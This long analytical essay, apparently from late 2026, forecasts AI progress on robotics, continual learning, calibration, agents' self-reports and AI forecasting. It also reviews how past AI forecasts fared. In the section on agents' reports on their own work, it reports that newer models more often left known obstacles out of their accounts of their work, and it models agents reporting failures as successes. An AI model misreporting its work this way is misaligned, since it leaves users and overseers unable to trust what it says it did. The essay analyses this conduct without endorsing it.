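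### Will robots work in unfamiliar homes by the end of 2027?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that robot hardware is already good enough, since people quickly learn to do useful work with current robots by remote control. In his view, the robots lack a mind that learns as quickly as a person's, so companies have to collect demonstrations of chores like dishes and laundry from a thousand different homes.

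Astra's results weaken this argument somewhat, because the model learned from demonstrations without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But the learning was narrow, since the notes helped much less as the tasks became less like the demonstrations.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a forecast from the researcher Ege Erdil, who doesn't expect full automation until around 2040. Erdil thinks that by next year AI will be able to control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Soft objects and speed are two of Astra's weak points on real robots, and this task involves both. A specialised policy trained on thousands of shirts could still do it at a particular table. Doing the same job unaided in a home the robot has never seen looks much less likely.

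The gap in physical action is closing quickly in simulation and on practised tasks, but there is little sign yet that it is closing in unfamiliar places, partly because so few tests take place there. The most useful new evidence in 2027 would be a trial in fifty ordinary homes, run by someone who doesn't sell the robot, with a count of every time a person has to help.

### What a colleague learns in a few weeks

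Even in office work, an agent may know less about the situation than a human colleague does. Within a few weeks, a new bookkeeper learns that one supplier always invoices late, that the manager means Thursday when she says "soon", and that nobody trusts a certain spreadsheet. Hardly any of this is in the files. An agent normally starts each session with the same weights, and knows only what its harness provides about the situation.

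In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel's main argument against early human-level AI is that models don't retain what they learn on the job. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get them to do small jobs for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated them five out of ten. His human editors also had flaws at first, but they improved by noticing what worked. A model could pick up his taste during a session but lost it when the session ended.

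He compared the usual remedy, writing better instructions, to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student a page of notes, which could never be good enough to teach the instrument.

AI companies could try to train all this knowledge into a model in advance. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *the next paradigm*, from June 2026, Patel explains why that is hard even when results are easy to check. Training requires a situation that thousands of copies of a model can attempt repeatedly from the same starting point. Companies can copy a software project for this purpose. A shop will block bots from its real website, but a company can build an imitation of the site. Nobody can replay an election campaign or a year at a particular firm.

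### Remedies and their measured effects

The simplest remedy is to let the model keep everything in its context, the text and images it can draw on during a session. If people take six months to become useful in a job, perhaps the context could hold six months of work. Learning in context is fast because the model stores so much about what it reads. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an older model, stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, about 35 million times as much as it stores in its weights for each token of training data.

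That is also why the method can need so much memory. An hour of video is about a million tokens, so by the same figures a 40-hour week of video would take up nearly 13 terabytes. Newer designs store less, but models also tend to do worse when a context is longer than those they trained on. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in context probably only recombines ideas the model already has, which would be a more basic limit.

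Notes require fewer resources. With them, Astra gained 20 percentage points on four robot tasks, one of the clearer measurements of how much notes help. The gain transferred poorly to other tasks, as one would expect from the saxophone comparison. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning available also helps, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, though that memory covers only one game.

Notes can also mislead. *When Memories Get Good* describes a note about apples that the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up where it didn't belong, while Claude ignored it. The post predicts that better notes and longer contexts will make this kind of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Patel's experience suggests one limit. When a coding agent summarised a long session to save space, the summary sometimes left out why he and the agent had made a change, and the agent then undid it.

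The most ambitious remedy is to update the weights themselves. Patel describes a method called on-policy self-distillation. After a week of work, a company has two versions of the same model, an experienced one with the whole week in its context (the teacher) and a fresh one without it (the student). The student attempts a task, and at each token training compares the probabilities that the two versions give to what could come next. A common measure of the difference is

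$$D = \sum_{w} p_{\text{student}}(w)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{student}}(w)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(w)}$$

where w runs over the possible next tokens. Suppose the next word decides which of two forms to use for a refund. The student gives the right form 5% and the teacher gives it 90%, so D is about 2.0. Training changes the student's weights to bring D towards zero, and the student ends up choosing the right form without having seen the week's work.

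This method needs no automatic checker, and it gives feedback on every word instead of one score at the end. But the student can learn only what the teacher worked out, and once the student has made a mistake, comparisons on the rest of the attempt are less useful. The method also doesn't solve the basic problem that weight updates normally need a lot of data. Patel's example of a system that already learns from use is the suggestion feature in the code editor Cursor, which draws on more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same goal. One employee's week of work supplies a tiny amount of data by comparison.

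He also speculates that a model could build simulations of its workplace and practise in them. A program called EfficientZero learned Atari games this way from two hours of real play, but a workplace is much harder to simulate than a game.

### Patel's view in November 2026

People at Anthropic have been more optimistic about learning on the job. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei thought the problem might be easier than it seems, and that researcher Sholto Douglas predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With a month of the year left, Douglas's prediction looks unlikely to come true unless having models keep good notes counts. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, which was online by June, says no frontier model could at that time learn by updating its weights during use.

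Patel now expects superintelligence much sooner, although his opinion of current agents has hardly changed. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build general intelligence. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Progress in mathematics persuaded him that AI without a child's ability to learn can still make great advances in fields where results are easy to check, and he thinks AI research is one of them. The automated researchers could then find a way for models to learn as people do.

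He still thinks agents' inability to learn limits what they can do at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says GPT-6 can solve famous problems in mathematics "but it can't be my video editor". His new date therefore depends on AI research being as easy to check as he believes. The small gains in the NanoGPT contest and METR's low opinion of AI-designed evaluations are reasons to doubt that.

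Agents are closing the gap with human colleagues within a single session, because contexts are getting longer and models use notes better, but over months the gap appears to be holding. In June, Patel described an agent for the end of 2027 that could work beside someone for a full week, get a thumbs up or down, and build what it had learned into its weights. A company could test for such learning by giving one agent the same kind of work for ten weeks, then comparing it with a fresh copy that has only the written notes. If the experienced agent does no better, it hasn't learned anything beyond what's in the notes.

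## Calibration and confident error

Gaps in a model's knowledge would matter less if the model could flag the answers its user should doubt. In 2026 the best models became much better at declining questions they would have got wrong, and AI forecasters roughly caught up with the best human ones. There is much less evidence that agents can judge their own work, and one recent result suggests otherwise.

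### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, a tester needs a confidence for each answer. One way is to ask the model for a percentage, and another is to read off the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. The tester then groups answers with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

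$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_g - \text{conf}_g\bigr|$$

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g, N is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Take an invented model that answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |
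| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 0 points | 0 |
| ECE | | | | | 10.5 points |

The model does most harm in the top group, because users are least likely to check those answers and one in five is wrong.

A model can have a low ECE and still be wrong most of the time. One that always gives 30% confidence and is right 30% of the time has an ECE of zero. Most people would rather use a model that always gives 60% confidence and is right 95% of the time, even though its ECE is 35 points.

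Humanity's Last Exam, released in early 2025, asked models for a confidence with each answer. The models got fewer than one question in ten right, with calibration errors above 70 points on a version of the measure that gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. Those models are long out of date. Newer values also need care, because calibration error on a hard exam falls as accuracy rises, even if the model is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that always gives 90% confidence has an expected calibration error of 82 points when it is right 8% of the time and 40 points when it is right half the time.

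### How tests reward guessing

Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3 for a team member's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025), argues that such errors begin in pre-training and persist because of how developers grade models afterwards.

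Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn a person's birthday only by seeing it in the training text. If many birthdays appear there exactly once, many others probably don't appear at all, and for those the model has learned only what a birthday looks like. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pre-trained model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share that appear only once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

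Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce these errors. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, including Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know".

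Suppose two models can each reliably answer 50 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the rest, while the second guesses and gets 10 more right and 40 wrong. Ordinary grading counts only correct answers, so the second model wins 60 to 50. If the grading also subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the second model would lose 20 to 50. A company that picks whichever version scores higher on ordinary benchmarks will therefore choose the model that guesses.

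Kalai and colleagues propose that each test should state a confidence target t in its instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect to score

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.2 points from answering when the penalty is 3, and −1 when it is 9, so it should answer in the first case and decline in the second.

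A tester can ask the same questions with several targets and check whether the model declines at the right point for each. This tests calibration without asking the model for percentages, which it may not give accurately and which would sound odd in ordinary conversation.

### Objections to the guessing argument

Human ratings can reward confident answers, just as test scores do. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model. Using models to grade other models can make the problem worse. People also prefer answers that agree with them, according to research cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). If these effects are strong, penalizing wrong answers on every benchmark would remove only part of the problem.

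Some researchers think the problem is permanent. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer the questions in a database, respond "I don't know" to everything else, and never state a falsehood. Xu's result therefore matters most for a model that has to answer every question, and hardly any users need such a model.

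Giving a model a search engine helps with facts it never learned. But ordinary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful, and search can't correct a mistake in the model's own calculation.

### Wrong answers and refusals in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer leaves the score unchanged, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

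When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. In Artificial Analysis' later results, the best score was 33 in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 44 in September. On 1 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version of the test that leaves out questions that had become too easy.

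Carbon led even though Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The first three rows below follow from the published scores, and the rest show the same answers scored with different penalties.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 58.6 |
| Wrong | 22 | 4.6 |
| Declined or partly right | 10 | 36.8 |
| Score with no penalty | 68 | 59 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 46 | 54 |
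| Score with a penalty of 3 | 2 | 45 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −130 | 17 |

When Fable 5.1 doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer 69% of the time, compared with 11% for Carbon. Someone who can easily check answers might still prefer Fable, but otherwise Carbon is the better choice. The last two rows probably understate how well both models would do, since the models might decline more often if they were told of a heavier penalty.

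The share of missed questions that a model answers wrongly, rather than declining to answer, is a poor measure on its own, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in November, at 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, so it got at most about half the questions right. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

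More capable models don't necessarily guess less. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its o3 model got 59% right and 33% wrong on PersonQA, a test of facts about people, while the older o1 got 47% right and 16% wrong. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o1 would have scored 31 per 100 questions and o3 would have scored 26.

Error rates that companies report for their own models warrant more caution than independent ones. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) notes that OpenAI's published scores for GPT-6 Astra were the model's best across all effort settings. It also quotes two Stanford researchers who say that the system card, the technical document released with the model, doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran the tests.

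The rise from near 0 to 54 in a year is good evidence that developers can reduce confident errors before every benchmark changes, which Kalai and colleagues doubted. But Fable, the most accurate model, also guesses a great deal, which suggests they were right about the incentive to guess. Grading has also started to change in some tests of longer work. In its version of the company Harvey's legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis now gives no credit to a document that contains a material falsehood, even if it meets every other requirement.

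A model with Fable's knowledge and Carbon's rate of wrong answers would have a net score of about 64. That is slightly optimistic, because some of Fable's right answers must be lucky guesses that a more cautious model wouldn't make. But models will learn more facts over the next year, so a best score above 64 by the end of 2027 looks likely, provided that Artificial Analysis doesn't make the questions harder again.

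### Agents' reports on their own work

An agent's report that it has finished a job is also an answer that may be wrong. Suppose an agent succeeds on a share s of its tasks and always reports those successes, but also reports success on a share f of its failures. The chance that a report of success is true is

$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,f}$$

OpenAI's agents have a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks. If they reported half of their failures as successes, 63% of their success reports would be true. If they reported only 10% of their failures as successes, 89% would be true. To reach 89% while still misreporting half of their failures, they would have to succeed on about 80% of the tasks. More honest reports could therefore help a user as much as a very large gain in ability.

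There is little good evidence on how f is changing. According to OpenAI's November system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). But the newer models were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. That is a step backwards in a more capable model, although "more likely" could mean a small or large difference.

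Better calibration wouldn't fix this fault, because a model that leaves out an obstacle it ran into has the information and doesn't report it. In other cases the model lacks the information, as in the robot tests where GPT-6 Astra often couldn't tell whether a movement had worked. Training that rewards complete reports might fix the omissions, but catching undetected failures requires better checks, such as a camera view of the shelf or a query to the airline's database.

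An agent should also ask for help at the right times. Suppose it isn't sure what an instruction means. A question would take up 5 minutes of the user's time, and a wrong interpretation would waste an hour. Asking pays if

$$(1-q)\times 60 > 5$$

where q is the chance that the agent's interpretation is right, so it should ask whenever q is below about 92%. An agent that gives itself 95% when it is right only 75% of the time will go ahead without asking. It will waste 15 minutes on average to save 5.

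OpenAI's records don't show whether its agents ask questions often enough. People stepped in during many of the successful longer tasks, but they may have done so because they noticed problems that the agent missed. To measure this, an evaluator could remove an essential detail from the instructions for half of a set of tasks, then count how often the agent asked about the missing detail and how often it asked unnecessary questions when the instructions were complete.

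Evidence also suggests that models have more information about their own accuracy than their answers reveal. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training but less so after reinforcement learning. If later training hides a usable signal of accuracy, developers may be able to recover it fairly quickly. However, all of this evidence comes from short questions, and an agent that has worked for five hours has had many more chances to make mistakes.

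### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasters now do very well on questions about world events. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a field of hundreds, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the best systems come from start-ups that build on ordinary language models. Some systems use models from different companies to research parts of a question and debate the answer.

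One tournament is weak evidence, because the winner among many entrants is usually lucky as well as skilled. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. Betting profits are also weak evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but Preseen missed the top five in the September Cup.

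ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still fall at least this far behind them by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 0.14 to 0.16, which are compatible with equal skill but also with a modest human lead.

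ForecastBench has dataset questions, about statistical series such as share prices, and market questions, which come from prediction platforms. In preliminary results, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions. Cassi's was the first named system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions.

The human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. It extends them statistically to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to object, but the objection is sound, and the institute warns that its extrapolation grows less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round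 with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. On market questions they can see the current price, and forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of 11 August. At least 442 scored worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after he corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. So most systems would have done better to copy the price exactly, and market questions can't show that the best AI or the superforecasters add much to the price. The dataset questions are stronger evidence for the AI systems because they don't come from a market.

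Professional forecasters on Metaculus have kept a clearer lead. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that they beat the bots by 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 (confidence interval 11 to 29), and that they still led individual bots in 2026. In February Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professionals by mid-2027. Given the Cup result, AI will more likely than not be ahead on ordinary short-term questions by the end of 2027.

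AI may take longer to get good at conditional questions, such as how a particular party winning an election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

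### World events and one's own work

AI can give good odds on an election but a poor account of whether it has fixed a bug, partly because these results come from different systems. The tournament winners are specialised products that spend a long time on each question, while a typical agent just adds a brief report at the end of a job. High rankings reflect knowledge and research as well as calibration, and Telling the Future says that forecasting agents are still sometimes overconfident.

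Feedback is probably the more important difference. An election has a public result, and a rule such as the Brier score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. Developers can also give a bot only the information available on some past date and rerun the same question with different instructions, which Hindustan Times says no human forecaster can do. Ordinary training for agents usually scores whether the work passes and gives no reward for an accurate warning that it has failed.

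Forecasters can also start from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. According to Telling the Future, AI's main advantage over people is that it can research base rates quickly and thoroughly. But an agent normally has no record of how often it succeeds at its own tasks. OpenAI's agents, for example, succeed on only a quarter of tasks that involve code for running models, and an agent doesn't know that unless its harness includes the figure.

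Supplying such figures would be easy and would improve calibration immediately. An agent that gave 25% for every task of that kind would have an ECE near zero. But the user still wouldn't know which quarter of the work had succeeded. To help with that, the agent would have to notice what went wrong on a particular task, which is harder because the same mistake often affects both the work and the check. An assistant that misses an email saying a restaurant has closed will miss it again when it reviews the booking. A forecaster who misreads the polls doesn't have this problem, because the votes are counted independently of the forecast.

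A second model with access to the original files could catch some of these errors, just as forecasting companies gain from combining models. It would help less if similar training led both models to make the same mistakes. By the end of 2027, an agent's reports of success should be fairly trustworthy where software can attach proof, such as a passed test or a confirmed reservation. Someone will probably still need to check an analysis or a research plan, however confident the agent is.

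## How forecasters have done and what they now expect

People still make most forecasts of AI progress, and their forecasts one or two years ahead have been far off in both directions. They have often underestimated how fast AI would master hard tests and expected it to change work sooner than it did. For the end of 2027, they now give similar-sounding events probabilities ranging from a few percent to more than 50%, partly because they disagree and partly because they define the events differently.

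### Forecasts that were too slow

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks over the next four years. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that typically pays them by a proper scoring rule, and each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems built by Steinhardt's group. The best score was then 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that the actual score was 50.3%.

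Steinhardt did the grading himself, which mattered little because the questions were about published scores. The deadline mattered more, because the 50.3% result came out on the last day, and the forecast would have looked much better if the contest had ended a day earlier. But scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, also beat the forecast, reaching about 68% against a predicted 57% or so. The forecasters had considered both results very unlikely.

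Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may explain part of the error. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. They used software without that limit and gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would be above 50% even in 2026. Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for the following year, as he explains in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

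The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about risks to humanity. The institute graded the forecasts itself and has published results for the first 38 of 172 questions. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups also underestimated AI scores on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY.

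Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' probabilities for those four outcomes have a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts' have 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. However, the four questions are closely related, so anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all of them wrong. Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat the algorithm either.

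The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of AI specialists, economists and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

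A reader of that report pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the median forecast implied about two. With so few problems, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from 12 to 62%. The forecast was still too low, because it was for the best published score. Luck usually inflates the highest of many scores on a short test, and a good forecast would have allowed for that.

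The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon went out of date even faster. In the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. The median expert also gave only a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to eight requires 1.4 doublings, which would take about ten months even at METR's old rate of one doubling every seven months.

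Forecasts of AI progress on the Millennium Prize problems have been both too slow and too fast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Claude's part in the Riemann proof seems to meet that description. The experts leaned the right way, but a 60% chance spread over about fifteen years implies a very small chance in the first two. McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve one in 2025, which was much too fast.

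### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027* made many numerical predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, graded them in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, a change that the scenario expected to take six months would take about nine months.

That figure depends on how they combined the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions, which they considered a worse method, gave 75%. In July they added a note that newer data suggested about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave 70 to 90%.

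The scenario's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where it expected scores to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey expected 88% by the end of that year, and the result was 81%. Faulty tests may have limited even a system that wrote only correct fixes to about 84%, so both forecasts may have misjudged the benchmark more than the models.

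How accurate the forecast of METR's time horizon was depends on which version is graded. Progress ran at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the published curve because it was the only one readers had.

In November, Lifland compared *AI 2027* with METR's inspection of Anthropic. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that if METR is right, the speedup from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. The speedup is a different quantity from the 65%, and much less certain. In February, it had been among the predictions that were behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025.

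Company leaders have set even tighter deadlines. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The first deadline had passed by September 2025. Eight months later, in May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*, so even Anthropic had not clearly reached 90%.

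No outside judge has graded Amodei's claim, and grading it would be hard because he did not specify whose code he meant. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to its effect on work, since Anthropic's staff reported only a 20 to 40% speedup when AI was probably already writing most of their code.

### A report that grades its own predictions

The State of AI Report, published each year by the investor Nathan Benaich and his firm Air Street Capital, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. A year later its authors grade each one as a hit, partial or miss and give a one-line reason. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists two hits, five partials and three misses among the ten predictions made in 2025.

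Benaich has invested in AI companies since 2013, according to *State of AI Report 2026*, so he has a financial interest in how the field appears to be doing. Readers can check the grades against the published reasons. The prediction that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard was graded a hit. Kimi K3 took first place on a web development leaderboard in July 2026, though according to the report this was not a general lead. The prediction that agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish was graded partial, because several teams reported discoveries but experts did not broadly agree that they were significant.

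With half credit for partly correct predictions, the ten predictions scored 45%, compared with 57% for all 69 that the report has graded since 2018. State of AI Report (2026) argues that its score shouldn't be compared with a coin flip, because most of its predictions are of unusual events, and someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well. That is fair, but the report gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether two hits in ten is good. It would be respectable if each event had been given a 30% chance, but terrible if each had been given an 80% chance.

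The report finds that its failed predictions were more often wrong about timing than about direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. It graded this as a miss a year later, but the prediction then came true. A forecast for the end of 2027 can likewise fail because what it predicts doesn't happen until 2028.

### Were scores underestimated and effects on work overestimated?

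The table below puts some of these cases side by side, with one from METR's 2025 trial of software developers.

| Forecast | Expected | Happened | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | too slow |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | about 68% | too slow |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | at least 33% | too slow |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% | too fast |
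| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly too slow |
| A major retailer's online sales through AI agents, 2026 | over 5% | not established | probably too fast |
| Developers' time per task with AI, early 2025 | 24% less | 19% more | too fast |

There is good evidence that people underestimate future benchmark scores, but it is not uniform. MATH and LiveCodeBench Pro both started near the bottom of the scale, while SWE-bench Verified started at 72%. Scores rise fastest in the middle of the scale, so forecasters who extrapolate in a straight line tend to underestimate progress on tests that models have just begun to solve and overestimate it on tests that models have nearly solved.

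The choice of forecasters may matter too. The survey that produced the 88% forecast was open to anyone interested. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the survey's median forecasts were close to the results on most benchmarks but about 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Because the errors varied by benchmark, forecasters can't correct them by adding a fixed amount to every predicted score.

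On one of Steinhardt's four benchmarks, however, progress was somewhat slower than forecast. The benchmark measured whether image-recognition systems could still identify pictures that someone had altered to fool them, and the forecast was 70.4%. This is a single old result, but it fits the later finding that agents' accuracy improved faster than their reliability.

People have overestimated only some of AI's effects on work. They overestimated how much time it saved, and shopping through agents has fallen short of expectations. But customers bought far more AI than forecasters expected, even though some were wrong about whether it saved them time. Respondents to the 2025 survey predicted only about half the combined revenue of the leading AI companies.

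Forecasts of AI's effects on work are also much harder to grade than forecasts of benchmark scores. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 estimated on average that AI made their coding four times as productive. METR's latest developer trial gave figures equivalent to between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought were too low. A forecast of a twofold gain by that date would be too low according to the survey and too high according to the trial.

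Results from the institute's tournament suggest that forecasters can overestimate the effects of other technologies too. The participants badly underestimated AI but overestimated green technology, in this case machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, which have to be installed and paid for, like AI at work. The median superforecaster expected these machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual total was 0.01 million.

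This record is a reason to raise cautious forecasts of end-of-2027 scores on hard, checkable tests where models now score in single digits, but not forecasts of time saved or jobs changed.

### What forecasters now expect

In the panel's latest forecast, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks they do. It must do so at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

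The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. With an 80% chance of that, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50/80). The median expert gives a conditional chance of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which would put the overall 50% date at about 2057. A conditional 25% by 2039 becomes 20% overall. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't give a figure for the end of 2027, but these numbers imply no more than a few percent.

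This median also hides a lot of disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from differences between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum criticises another of the panel's questions, in which even the slowest scenario for 2030 comes close to AGI. That question also asks panellists to predict how many of them will later choose each scenario, so their answers depend partly on what they expect their colleagues to think. The same is true of the AGI question.

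Metaculus forecasters predict when AI will reach two milestones. For "weakly general AI", one system has to master an old video game, do well on two written tests and pass a short Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person. The first "general AI" has to pass a longer Turing test, do well on harder written tests and assemble a model car. In early 2026 the median forecasts were February 2028 and July 2033, according to Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*. By late July, Metaculus's own list of questions showed August 2028 and October 2032. These medians predate most of the autumn's results, so they may have moved a good deal since.

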